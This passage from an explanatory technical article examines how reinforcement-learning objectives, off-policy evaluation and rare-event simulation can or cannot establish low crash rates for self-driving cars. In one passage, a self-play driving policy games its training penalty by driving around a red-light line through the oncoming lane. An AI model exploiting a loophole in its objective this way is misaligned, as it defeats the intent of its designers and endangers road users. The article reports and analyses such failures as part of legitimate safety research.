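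The most practical improvement may be to choose an easier goal. If the assessor is 90% confident that the car is ten times safer than human drivers, instead of 100 times, the requirement rises only from 69 million clean miles to 76 million. The 100-times goal therefore saves few miles, and it makes the 90% much harder to defend. For a car that is twice as safe, the requirement is 137 million miles, still half the classical figure. Waymo could cite its injury record to support a belief that its next version will be twice as safe as human drivers. A company without driverless miles would have to rely on simulation, supervised tests and its backup systems.

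## What reinforcement learning objectives can guarantee about crashes

Penalising crashes heavily during training may not give a developer good reason to trust a policy before testing, because reinforcement learning maximises average reward and a very rare crash barely changes the average. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued in 2016 that no choice of penalty solves this, and that safety has to come from hard constraints outside the learned part of the system. Simulated driving is now so easy to generate that one of their premises no longer holds inside a simulator, but most of the argument still applies.

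### The variance argument

Suppose a car is learning to overtake. A run without a crash earns a reward between −1 and 1, depending on whether and how smoothly the car overtakes. A run with a crash earns −r. If the policy crashes with probability p, the crashes lower its average reward by pr. When pr is negligible, a reckless policy can score higher than a careful one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that r must be much larger than 1/p.

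With a penalty that large, the best policy really would be safe. If some policy never crashes, its average reward is at least −1, and the best policy has to match that. A policy that crashes with probability p averages at most 1 − p − pr, so for the best policy

1 − p − pr ≥ −1, which gives p ≤ 2/(r + 1).

With r = 10⁷, the best policy would crash in at most one run in five million. However, this bound applies only to the policy with the highest true average, and training has to estimate averages from a sample of runs.

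Estimates of the average reward are very noisy because the variance of the reward is roughly pr², where p is the probability of a crash in a run and r is the penalty for a crash. Suppose p = 10⁻⁶ and r = 10⁷. Crashes then lower the average reward by 10, but the standard deviation of the reward is about √(10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁴) = 10⁴. The average over N runs has a standard error of 10⁴/√N, so estimating the average reward to within ±1 takes about 10⁸ runs.

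A smaller penalty wouldn't help, because it would shrink the effect of crashes on the average as much as it shrinks the noise. For any value of r, the standard deviation is 1/√p times the size of the effect, which here is a factor of 1,000. As with road miles, the precision depends on the number of crashes. About 100 of the 10⁸ runs end in a crash, which determines the crash rate to within about 10%, and this corresponds to the ±1. The difficulty comes from the rarity of crashes, which the large penalty only makes visible in the variance.

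Besides the average reward, RL also has to estimate its gradient, the direction in which to adjust the network's weights. This estimate gets noisier as the number of decisions in a run grows, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues count about 250 decisions in a 25-second merge. A common remedy is to subtract an expected reward from each run's reward and use only the difference, but they argue that this expected reward is just as hard to estimate.

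### How large a penalty is needed?

The requirement that r be much larger than 1/p covers the worst case, in which a policy gains a lot by taking a small risk. A smaller penalty can be enough in other cases. In the left-turn example from the start, a hasty policy collided once in a hundred turns and a patient one once in a million, so 1/p for the patient policy is a million. Yet raising the collision penalty from 1 to only 10 lowers the hasty policy's average to 0.69, just below the patient policy's 0.70.

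RL chooses among many more than two policies. Each step in that example reduces the reward by 0.01, so finishing one step sooner increases the expected reward whenever it adds less than about 0.01/r to the collision probability, where r is the collision penalty. To rule out trades that add more than one collision in a million turns, r has to be about 10,000. In general, the penalty has to exceed g/p, where g is the reward gained by taking the risk and p is the added collision probability.

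An explicit crash penalty may not be necessary. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) describes an agent that learned to drive safely with a crash penalty of zero, where a collision only ended the reward. The reward also includes a continuous signal that favours safe driving, so the agent gets feedback long before a crash. This is good evidence that a policy can learn to avoid common crashes without a large penalty. It has little bearing on crashes that happen once in a million runs, because the reward lost to them again has almost no effect on the average.

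RL reduces crashes while they are still frequent. *Apollo World* (2026) reports that the controlled car collided in 0.32% of standard simulated tests after supervised training and in 0.07% after reinforcement fine-tuning. Its average distance from the recorded human path rose from 0.74 to 0.78 metres, so the policy became safer by driving slightly less like the people in its data. At 0.07%, about one test in 1,400 still ends in a collision, which gives the learner plenty of examples. In a set of denser traffic scenes, the collision rate ranged from 2.1% to 15.6%, depending on how aggressive the driving was.

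### Self-play over a billion miles

A learner also has to sample about 1/p runs, on average, before a crash occurs. This obstacle has shrunk the most, because simulated driving has become inexpensive. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes training a driving policy in a simulator called Gigaflow over 1.6 billion km, or about a billion miles. Human drivers would have roughly ten fatal crashes over that distance. The training took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors, at under $5 per million km. At that price, simulating the 8.8 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for measuring the human death rate to within 20% would cost about $70,000.

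In self-play, copies of the same policy control all the moving traffic, including cyclists and pedestrians. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used a small version in 2016, with two groups of simulated cars that took turns learning. Gigaflow gives each copy randomly chosen reward weights, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. These drivers often create danger, so training doesn't need 1/p careful runs to produce each crash. Training also discards up to 80% of the recorded moments, those in which events went about as expected. A second network learns to estimate how well things will go from any position, and it assigns low values to a car taking a corner too fast. The policy can therefore learn from dangerous situations that don't end in a crash.

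Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran a long test in which every road user was a copy of the trained policy. The copies averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. These figures are hard to compare because the cars' movements had less random noise in the test than in training, and every road user had settings that put safety first. The distance and time also imply an average speed of only about 20 km/h. The test does show that these copies can share a road for a very long time, which no one had demonstrated before.

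The policy did much worse in other traffic. In Waymax, a simulator built on recorded human driving, the Gigaflow policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed them all and judged that the policy was at fault in five and could have avoided them. They attribute the rest to scenarios that began with a collision or to bad driving by other simulated cars, such as swerving into the policy's car. Each scenario covers less than 100 metres, so five collisions still mean at least one at-fault collision per 900 km. In its own simulator, the policy drove more than 3,000 times farther between incidents. The Waymax scenarios contain far more merges, turns and pedestrians per kilometre than ordinary driving, which explains some of the gap, but a figure that can change this much with the surrounding traffic is not a usable estimate of the crash rate on real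 roads.

*SPACeR* (2025) raises a related concern, that policies trained only against themselves may drift away from human habits and fail to coordinate safely with people. A little human data may help. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained by self-play on 100 maps caused collisions in 28.9% of tests among rule-based cars, and adding 30 minutes of human driving cut this to 16.8%. Without human data, training on more maps also lowered the rate, from 42.8% with 10 maps to 3.2% with 10,000. The rate with 50,000 maps was 3.8%, a difference within the margin of error.

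In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried a similar approach on a detailed map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to deploy a car. Their policies had 57 to 630 years of driving practice, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. On routes in CARLA, a widely used open simulator, they scored 17 to 30 out of 100, while Gigaflow scored 92 to 99. Their better policy collided with other cars and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow's and lost most of its points for other reasons, such as running red lights.

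Sisask and colleagues watched 110 of these violations and attributed most of them to a difference between CARLA's rule and the one used in training, but in 16% the policy had found a loophole. Training penalised the car for crossing a line at the junction while the light was red. The line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the policy learned to drive around it through the oncoming lane. Even a policy that perfectly optimised this objective would not be safe, because the objective penalises crossing the line rather than running the red light.

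These policies also receive the exact positions and speeds of nearby traffic from the simulator, which hardly any on-board sensor could supply, according to *Pictura* (2026). *Pictura* and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) therefore give the policy a simplified camera view, and the latter trains by imitation inside self-play to keep the amount of experience manageable. Self-play is also not always better than training one car among scripted traffic. In *DriveZero*, it brought no consistent advantage across six simulated tests, even with twice as many training updates.

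### A limit on expected cost

Instead of guessing a penalty, a developer can state the acceptable crash rate directly. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost cₜ to every step and asks for the policy with the highest reward among those that keep the expected cost low:

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d.

If the cost is 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise, and there is no discounting (γ = 1), the expected cost is the expected number of collisions per run. The probability of at least one collision can't exceed that number. A policy that truly keeps the expected cost within the limit d therefore has a collision probability of at most d, so d serves as the ε in a safety guarantee.

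Discounting weakens this guarantee. With a cost discount of 0.99 per step, a collision at step 250 counts for only 0.08, so the limit allows up to twelve times as many collisions at that point. Changing the cost can remove its connection to collisions. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses a continuous cost between 0 and 1, based on a learned estimate of which movements are safe. This gives the learner a signal before a collision happens, but limiting the total cost limits the collision probability only if every collision is certain to add a known amount.

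A limit on average risk also lets the policy concentrate its risk in a few turns. If the limit in the left-turn example is one collision in 10,000 turns, the hasty policy exceeds it and the patient one stays far below it. A policy earns the most reward within the limit by driving hastily in about 1% of turns and patiently in the rest. Passengers on the hasty turns would face a collision risk a hundred times the limit, even though the average would still meet it.

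Most training methods enforce the limit with a multiplier λ. As *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) sets out for driving, the learner solves

min over π, max over λ ≥ 0, of −Jᵣ(π) + λ(J꜀(π) − d),

where Jᵣ and J꜀ are the expected reward and cost. In practice, the algorithm runs a batch of drives, raises λ if the average cost was above d, lowers it if the cost was below d, and then updates the policy. For any fixed λ, this is ordinary RL with a crash penalty of λ. The algorithm finds the penalty automatically, but the noise that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues described remains.

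Suppose the limit d is 10⁻⁶ crashes per run, the policy's true crash rate is exactly at that limit, and each batch has 10,000 runs. In 99% of batches no car crashes, so the measured crash rate is zero and the algorithm relaxes the penalty. In a batch with one crash, the measured rate is 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the limit, and the algorithm raises the penalty sharply. Almost all of these adjustments are responses to chance. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) similarly explains that these methods often fail to eliminate violations because the learner has less to learn from as violations become rarer.

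*Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) describes an algorithm that gets more training data from each violation in simulated drives. It labels every moment before a violation with the number of steps that remained, and a separate network learns to predict this number. One collision then provides dozens of examples of how danger builds up, but they all come from the same kind of collision, and the network gets no examples of kinds that never occurred in training.

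Training therefore limits only the measured cost, and the true cost can be higher. To show with 95% confidence that the final policy meets the limit d = 10⁻⁶, a tester still needs about 3 million new runs of that policy without a collision. Runs from training don't count, because training selected the policy for doing well on them.

### A penalty on the worst outcomes

Another way to give rare disasters more weight is to optimise only the bad end of the distribution. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure that comes from finance, is the average loss in the worst fraction α of outcomes. If L is the loss in a run and VaR is the threshold that L exceeds with probability α, then for a continuous loss

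CVaR(L) = E[L | L ≥ VaR].

Minimising CVaR at α = 0.05 means choosing the policy with the lowest average loss over its worst 5% of drives, with no weight given to the other 95%.

A bound on CVaR also bounds the probability of failure. If the average loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes is no higher than some level, the loss exceeds that level with probability at most α. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) uses this in a driving planner that doesn't rely on RL. At each moment the planner samples several possible futures for the surrounding traffic, calculates how badly the car's plan would violate a safe distance in each, and penalises the average of the worst cases. The loss grows with the size of the violation, so near misses count too and give the planner much more information than collisions alone would. But if it samples 100 futures at a time, a danger with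 a probability of one in a million will be missing from all 100 about 9,999 times in 10,000.

The same problem affects training that minimises CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction α of runs. If a policy crashes once in a million runs, the worst 5% of those runs contain one crash and 49,999 drives that were only slow or uncomfortable. When the loss is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, CVaR equals p/α for any crash probability p below α. At α = 0.05 this is 20 times the ordinary average, so minimising it has the same effect as multiplying the crash penalty by 20. A developer could choose α = 10⁻⁶ instead, but then only one run in a million would count towards the objective.

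*Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) applies CVaR to junctions without traffic lights. Returns there fall into separate clusters, high for a clean crossing and low for a collision, and an average hides the low cluster. The method trains networks to predict the distribution of returns as a list of quantiles, then chooses actions whose worst quantiles look good. This should help when collisions are fairly common. But with 32 equally spaced quantiles, each one represents about 3% of outcomes, so a cluster with a probability of one in a million would not appear in the prediction.

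Training on the worst cases can also be unstable, because the usual methods throw away most of the data. *Return Capping* (2025) keeps all runs and caps the returns of the good ones. In one of its experiments, a simplified driving task, a vehicle crosses a grid to a goal worth 80 points, and each stretch of road has a small, medium or large random penalty. At α = 0.05, an established CVaR method averaged well below the others because two of its training runs failed. The large penalty comes up 30% of the time, so the experiment is about variable journeys and has little to do with rare crashes.

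### Off-policy evaluation and exploding weights

A developer who already has a controller that works might settle for a relative promise, that the new policy will do no worse. If ρ(π) is a policy's average return, the requirement is

Pr[ρ(π_new) ≥ ρ(π_base)] ≥ 1 − δ.

This avoids choosing an absolute crash rate, but it inherits whatever crash rate the baseline policy has. It also applies to average return, so a faster policy could meet it and still crash more often than the baseline, as in the example of the hasty left turn.

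Ideally, the developer would check the requirement before the new policy drives anywhere, using recordings of the old one. This is off-policy evaluation. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, do it with importance sampling, a reweighting method that testers also use to study rare crashes in simulation. Each recorded run gets the weight

w = ∏ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ),

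the product over all steps of how much likelier the new policy was to choose the recorded action. If the new policy would have produced a run twice as often, the run counts twice. The average of wR over all runs is then a correct estimate of the new policy's return, without any model of how traffic behaves.

But a run's weight is the product of the ratios at all its decisions. If the ratio is 1.1 at each of the 250 decisions in a merge, the weight is 1.1²⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁰. If it is 0.9 throughout, the weight is about 4 × 10⁻¹². Typical weights are less extreme, because the ratios partly cancel. When each ratio is equally likely to be 1.1 or 0.9, the average squared weight is 1.01²⁵⁰ ≈ 12, so the recordings are about as informative as a twelfth as many runs of the new policy. When the ratios are 1.3 and 0.7, the average squared weight is about 2 billion, and the recordings are practically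 useless.

Thomas and colleagues show how badly this affects confidence bounds. They used 100,000 runs of mountain car, a standard RL exercise in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The runs had only 20 steps and returns between 0 and 1. The largest possible weight was still over a billion, although the largest weighted return that occurred was about 316. Their average was 0.191, and four methods gave these lower bounds on the true return from the same data:

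| Method | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| Chernoff–Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Thomas and colleagues | 0.154 |

The first two bounds are useless because the return is already known to be at least 0. They are so low because a billion-fold weight could have appeared in the data. Thomas and colleagues cap every weighted return at a threshold c, here about 100. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a valid lower bound on the true one. To avoid fitting the threshold to the result, they choose c using a twentieth of the data and calculate the bound from the rest.

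This works well for average returns but not for crash probabilities. Suppose R is 1 for a run without a crash, and the tester wants to show that its average is above 1 − 10⁻⁶. With the mild ratios of 1.1 and 0.9, the scatter in the weights alone would make the bound require around 80 trillion recorded runs. Estimating the weighted crashes directly would be less noisy, but the cap would then no longer be safe, because it could hide the crashes that the new policy makes more likely.

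The recordings must also contain the actions that the new policy would take. According to the review *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they need to cover only the situations this policy would reach, which is easier than covering what is needed to find the best policy. But a rule-based controller always takes the same action in the same situation, so its recordings contain no evidence about any other action. Thomas and colleagues' bound remains valid in this case because it treats the missing runs as having earned no reward, but this usually makes the bound too low to be useful.

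*High Confidence Policy Improvement*, a companion paper by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, turns the method into a training algorithm. The user chooses a minimum return and a δ, and the algorithm returns a policy below that minimum with probability at most δ. The paper tests it on a grid of 16 squares, mountain car and online advertising, where mistakes do far less harm than in traffic. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) adds a learned model of the environment to get tighter intervals from less data, but the intervals are only approximate. *PERRY* (2025) combines real and synthetic data for the same purpose.

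Developers more often use the cruder method of measuring how closely a new policy's choices match recorded human driving, which can be misleading. When Goff and colleagues compared three policies, only the one with the smallest error on recordings (0.361, against 0.369 and 0.394) failed when it had to control the simulated car. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, found an even weaker link between errors on recordings and driving performance than earlier studies had. One reason for the weak link is that small errors add up once the policy controls the car, as they do after imitation learning.

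### Handing over to a baseline policy

A car can compare single actions as it drives, instead of comparing whole policies in advance. *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) lets RL intervene only when a rule-based policy seems to be performing poorly and confidence in the RL policy is high. *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2023) develops the idea into "uncertainty-bound" RL.

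The system trains ten networks, each of which estimates the return if the car takes a given action now and then follows the baseline policy. A standard RL theorem shows that if these estimates were exact, departing from the baseline only for actions with a higher return would produce a policy at least as good as the baseline in every situation. Because the estimates are not exact, the car takes the learned action only if its average estimated return is higher than that of the baseline's action, a large enough share of the networks also estimate it to be higher, and training has covered similar situations often enough. Otherwise the car follows the baseline policy. The developers set the thresholds by hand.

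Zhou and colleagues tested this in CARLA on an unprotected left turn at a T-junction, with 1,000 attempts per test. The RL policy alone did worse than the baseline for roughly the first 120,000 training steps. The combined system outperformed the baseline throughout, and its success rate rose from 67.2% to 94.8% as training continued. These results support letting a half-trained policy act only where it seems reliable. However, 52 of the 1,000 attempts in the best test ended in a collision or with the car stuck, while Bouton and colleagues required a collision probability of at most one in 10,000 for a left turn.

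The reward in this experiment also favours acting quickly. It is 1 for success and 0 for either a collision or getting stuck. The return is discounted by 0.995 at each of ten steps a second, so waiting one more second reduces it by about 5%. Waiting therefore gives a higher expected return only if it raises the chance of success by more than about 5%. Even with perfect estimates, the system could "outperform the baseline" and still collide more often.

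*Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that learns from data collected while driving and bases its decisions on a worst-case confidence value. The goal is a policy that never gets worse with more training, and the system's measured performance reportedly matched or beat the default policy's at every stage. The team tested it in simulation and on an experimental vehicle, which they demonstrated at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics. Real-world tests are rare in this literature, so this is valuable evidence that the approach can run on a car. However, a demonstration vehicle can't drive nearly far enough to reveal a difference in rare crashes.

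### What disagreement between networks measures

The vote in uncertainty-bound RL depends on an ensemble, which is a set of networks that start from different random weights, and on the bootstrap, which gives each network a different random sample of the same data. The networks tend to converge on the same answer where data are plentiful but often keep some of their initial differences where data are sparse. The spread between them therefore indicates how much the answer depends on chance in training.

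Disagreement within an ensemble can reveal unfamiliar situations. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, trained an ensemble on simulated highway driving. Its uncertainty rose to an unacceptable level in situations far from the training data, and the car could then choose a safe action instead. *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* also uses an ensemble and measures uncertainty by how much its CVaR estimates differ.

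The spread is still not a confidence bound, because the networks can all make the same error. Suppose the data contain 1,000 left turns and no collisions. Every bootstrap sample will then also have no collisions, and ten well-trained networks could all estimate a collision probability of zero, even though the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3%. The networks also share their design, inputs and simulator. In Zhou and colleagues' system, each experience has an 80% chance of being used to train any given network, so the networks learn from largely the same data.

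Zhou and colleagues' examples show that the signal can be weak. In a situation that one of their networks had trained on 431 times, the variance between the ten estimates was 0.005. In a situation that training had never covered, it was 0.017, only about three times as high. A threshold between these values would separate the two situations, but it is not guaranteed to separate other pairs.

Ten networks are too few to establish a low failure probability, even if they were independent draws from a perfectly calibrated distribution. If all ten favour the learned action, the 95% upper bound on the share of draws that would not is 26%. Thousands of networks would narrow this bound, but they would only give a more precise estimate of what the training data imply. Turning the spread among networks into a safety guarantee requires new test runs to measure how often the car crashes when the networks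 agree.

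## Estimating rare crashes in simulation

Simulation can supply the new test runs needed to estimate a crash probability, but estimating a probability of 10⁻⁶ to within 10% takes about 10⁸ runs, as in the overtaking example. A simplified simulator like Gigaflow could run that many with little compute, but simulators that run a complete driving system are far slower. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the open-source driving system Autoware on a simulated urban route. About 3,500 laps took 936 hours on several cloud servers, so 10⁸ laps would take about 3,000 years at the same pace.

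Testers therefore make crashes more common in the simulator and correct the estimate for this afterwards. This can reduce the number of runs needed a thousandfold or more, but the result is still only an estimate of the crash probability in the simulator, and even that estimate can be badly wrong.

### Importance sampling

The usual correction is importance sampling, which Thomas and colleagues applied to recorded runs. They changed the policy and kept the environment fixed. Crash testers change the traffic instead of the policy.

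Let P(x) be the probability of a run x in ordinary traffic, where x lists everyone's starting position and every later manoeuvre of the other road users. The tester designs altered traffic q, in which dangerous manoeuvres are more common, and simulates n runs in it. Each run gets the weight

W(x) = P(x)/q(x) = ∏ P(uₜ | sₜ) / q(uₜ | sₜ),

where uₜ is what the other road users do in situation sₜ. The estimated crash probability is the total weight of the runs that crashed, divided by n.

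Suppose a neighbouring car would cut in once in 10,000 runs in ordinary traffic, and the tester raises this to once in ten. A run with the cut-in is then 1,000 times as likely as before, so its weight is 0.001. A run without it has a weight of 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11.

Suppose the car crashes in 10% of the altered runs and every crash has a weight of 10⁻⁵. The estimated crash probability is 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁶. Its relative error after n runs is √(0.9/(0.1n)), which falls to 10% at n = 900. In this ideal case, 900 altered runs give the same relative error as 100 million ordinary runs.

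Real weights vary from run to run, and they can become extremely large when ratios are multiplied over hundreds of steps, as in off-policy evaluation. The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), limits this by altering only one vehicle at a time, and only at moments when it could cause a crash, so the ratio at every other step is exactly 1.

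### A crash type that never appears

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average only if the altered traffic can produce every crash that ordinary traffic can. Suppose the crashes in the example all follow cut-ins, but the policy also hits pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans, with probability 9 × 10⁻⁶ per run. The tester didn't think of this, so the altered traffic has no parked vans. The true crash probability is 10⁻⁵, but 900 runs give an estimate of 10⁻⁶ with a standard error of 10%. The estimate is ten times too low, and more runs would reduce the standard error without correcting it.

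Giving every event some small chance meets the mathematical condition but doesn't help much in practice. If the pedestrian crash occurs in one altered run in a million, it has a weight of 9, and the estimate is correct on average. But 900 runs have a 99.9% chance of containing no such crash. If one does occur, the estimate jumps to about 0.01, a thousand times too high. Until then, the calculated standard error doesn't reflect this risk, because it depends only on crashes that occurred.

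Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that, even in a very simple case, an estimate of the failure probability can be far too low while its error looks acceptable. In their example, a normally distributed quantity causes a failure if it is above γ or below −kγ, and the tester samples only around γ. With γ = 5 and k = 0.9, low-side failures are 12 times as likely as high-side ones, but sampling around γ would produce a low-side failure only about once in 10²¹ draws. The estimate would therefore be 13 times too low.

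To rule this out, Arief and colleagues want an estimator with an "efficiency certificate", which means that, with confidence 1−δ, its relative error stays within a chosen limit using a number of runs that grows only polynomially in log(1/p). If p falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², log(1/p) doubles, so the number of runs might double or quadruple, while plain simulation would require a million times as many. To earn the certificate, an estimator must sample around every "dominating point", roughly the most likely failure in each separate region of failures. Nobody knows these regions in advance for a learned policy, so they settle for a relaxed certificate, under which the estimate may be too high but is very unlikely to be much too low.

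The method first collects runs by any means and labels each as safe or failed. It then trains a neural network to separate the two groups and moves the boundary until the failure region includes everything that the safe runs have not ruled out. Finally, it searches for all the dominating points of this enlarged region and samples around each.

A safe run can rule out failures in other cases only under an assumption called orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if some conditions cause a failure, more extreme ones do too. For example, if the car avoids a crash when the vehicle ahead brakes at 6 m/s², it must also avoid one at 4 m/s². This is plausible for braking, but it isn't true of traffic in general. A pedestrian who walks faster may be across the lane before the car arrives. A neural network could also handle hard braking but fail at a gentler rate that its training covered poorly.

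The proof also assumes normally distributed inputs, though Arief and colleagues expect it to extend to some other distributions. In their driving example, a lead vehicle changed its acceleration at random 15 times in a minute, and the car behind followed a standard formula for keeping its distance. They report that the method needed about 400 seconds for an estimate that would take plain simulation 3.7 months. However, the controller was a formula, and it would be hard to argue that a network driving from camera images meets the same condition.

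### The cross-entropy method

A tester also needs a way to find a good altered traffic distribution q. The ideal q would produce only crashes, in the same proportions as ordinary traffic. Every weight would then equal p, and a single run would give the exact answer, but constructing this q requires already knowing p.

The cross-entropy method searches for suitable traffic settings in rounds. The tester first simulates ordinary traffic, picks out the most dangerous 1% of runs, and adjusts the settings to make similar runs more likely. The next round starts from the adjusted traffic, so its most dangerous 1% is more dangerous than before. After the last round, the tester draws a new sample using the best settings found and calculates the weighted estimate.

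In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) tried this on a simulated 2 km stretch of I-80 in California. The tested car shared the road with five others, controlled by a neural network trained on recordings of real traffic there. The method could vary the cars' starting positions, speeds and angles, and 404 of the network's weights. It estimated the probability that the time to collision would fall below a threshold such as 0.14 seconds, so the results are not crash rates per mile.

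For a policy that drove by lidar, the estimates at 0.14 seconds were:

| Method | Runs in the estimate | Dangerous runs per million |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 1.3 million | 12.4 ± 3.1 |
| Plain simulation | 100,000 | 20 ± 14 |
| Cross-entropy | 100,000 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |

The cross-entropy estimate is more precise than the plain one with the same number of runs, but the table leaves out the 100 rounds of 5,000 runs needed to find the altered traffic. If all 600,000 runs had gone to plain simulation, its standard error would have been about 4.6 per million, roughly half that of cross-entropy. The method did better on a policy that drove from camera images, where the search took only 20,000 runs and the estimate 50,000. Plain simulation would have needed roughly 180,000 to 320,000 runs for the same precision. O'Kelly and colleagues report that the method produced 2 to 20 times as many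 dangerous runs as plain simulation, far short of the factor of 100,000 in the ideal example. The events were fairly common, at one in 100,000 runs or more, and the method's advantage grows as events get rarer.

The cross-entropy method can easily miss a type of crash, because it can only adjust the parameters of the sampling distribution it is given. Arief and colleagues tested it on a problem with two failure regions and probabilities as low as 10⁻²⁴. A version that concentrated its samples around a single centre found only one region. Its estimates were about 50% too low, though their apparent error was usually below 5%. A version with two centres did well, but choosing two requires knowing how many failure regions there are.

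### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare crash through a series of less rare near misses. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) traces the idea back to 1951. If f measures how close a run came to a crash, with lower values closer, and L₁ > L₂ > … > L_K are thresholds ending at a crash, then

p = P(f < L₁) × P(f < L₂ | f < L₁) × … × P(f < L_K | f < L_{K−1}).

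Six levels with a probability of 10% each give an overall probability of 10⁻⁶. At each level, the tester discards the runs that didn't get below the threshold and replaces them with copies of those that did. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) re-simulates each copy from an intermediate moment so that the copies develop differently. If the levels were independent, 5,400 runs per level, or about 32,000 in total, would give a 10% error.

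Splitting doesn't require the tester to design altered traffic, and *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) argues that this makes it good at finding very different kinds of failure. *Adaptive Splitting* adds that the estimate converges to the true value as the number of runs grows, which adaptive importance sampling doesn't guarantee. With a limited number of runs, though, splitting can miss crashes. Its estimate was 30–40% too low on Arief and colleagues' problem with two failure regions.

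The choice of f matters a lot. If f is the time to collision with visible road users, a pedestrian hidden behind a van doesn't affect it until the last second. Runs that are about to end in a collision with that pedestrian therefore look safe, and the method discards most of them at the first level.

### Traffic trained to cause crashes

Reinforcement learning can also design the altered traffic. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) trains a network that sets, at each moment, the probability that the most dangerous vehicle near the tested car makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as a sudden cut-in. All other vehicles drive as people do in recorded traffic.

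Each crash brings the network a penalty that grows with the crash's weight. This trains the network to produce traffic in which crashes have small weights, so the estimate has little variance. At first, crashes are too rare for the network to learn from, as they are for driving policies in training. Feng and colleagues therefore remove all time steps at which no crash was close, which left 0.2% of them on a two-lane highway.

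They counted how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

| Setting | Plain traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| Highway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
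| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the test tracks, a real car running Autoware drove among virtual vehicles that only its software could detect.

The highway result is the most convincing because Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million tests in plain traffic to check it. The trained traffic caused a crash in 0.3% of tests, and after weighting, its crash rate agreed with the plain-traffic rate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per test. However, the plain-traffic rate comes from only about 37 crashes. A type of crash that makes up less than a twelfth of the total could easily be missing from those 37, so the check would not show whether the trained traffic had also failed to produce it. The track estimate from 156 tests cannot be checked the same way, because that would take 25 million tests, too many to drive on a real track.

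An alternative training scheme in the same study collected its data with the traffic it was currently training. That traffic caused more and more crashes as training went on, but the scheme still underestimated the crash rate. A high crash count is therefore not evidence that the traffic covers every kind of crash.

In the same line of work, Liu and colleagues tested Autoware in 2026 and estimated its crash rate at 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, about 1,000 times the human rate. That is about one crash every 330 miles, so plain simulation would produce about 100 crashes in 33,000 miles. The result therefore doesn't show how well the method works on a car as safe as Waymo's.

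Liu and colleagues decide which moments are dangerous by estimating how likely a human driver would be to crash in them. This is reasonable when nobody can look inside the tested system, but a learned policy may fail where a person never would. In one of their tests, another car edged slightly towards Autoware in a roundabout, and Autoware replanned its path and got stuck. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it. The test found this fault because it was fairly common. A much rarer fault, at a moment any human driver would handle easily, would occur only at its natural rate and probably not appear in 3,500 laps.

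### Searching for a crash

Many simulation tests look for crashes without estimating how often they happen. Liu and colleagues did this in a separate test of 14 driving skills, of which Autoware passed six. It collided in 79% of the cases where a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk and in 2.6% of the unprotected left turns. The testers deliberately included hard cases more often than a car would meet them on the road, so these percentages are not crash probabilities, and the 2.6% can't be compared with Bouton and colleagues' limit of one collision in 10,000 left turns.

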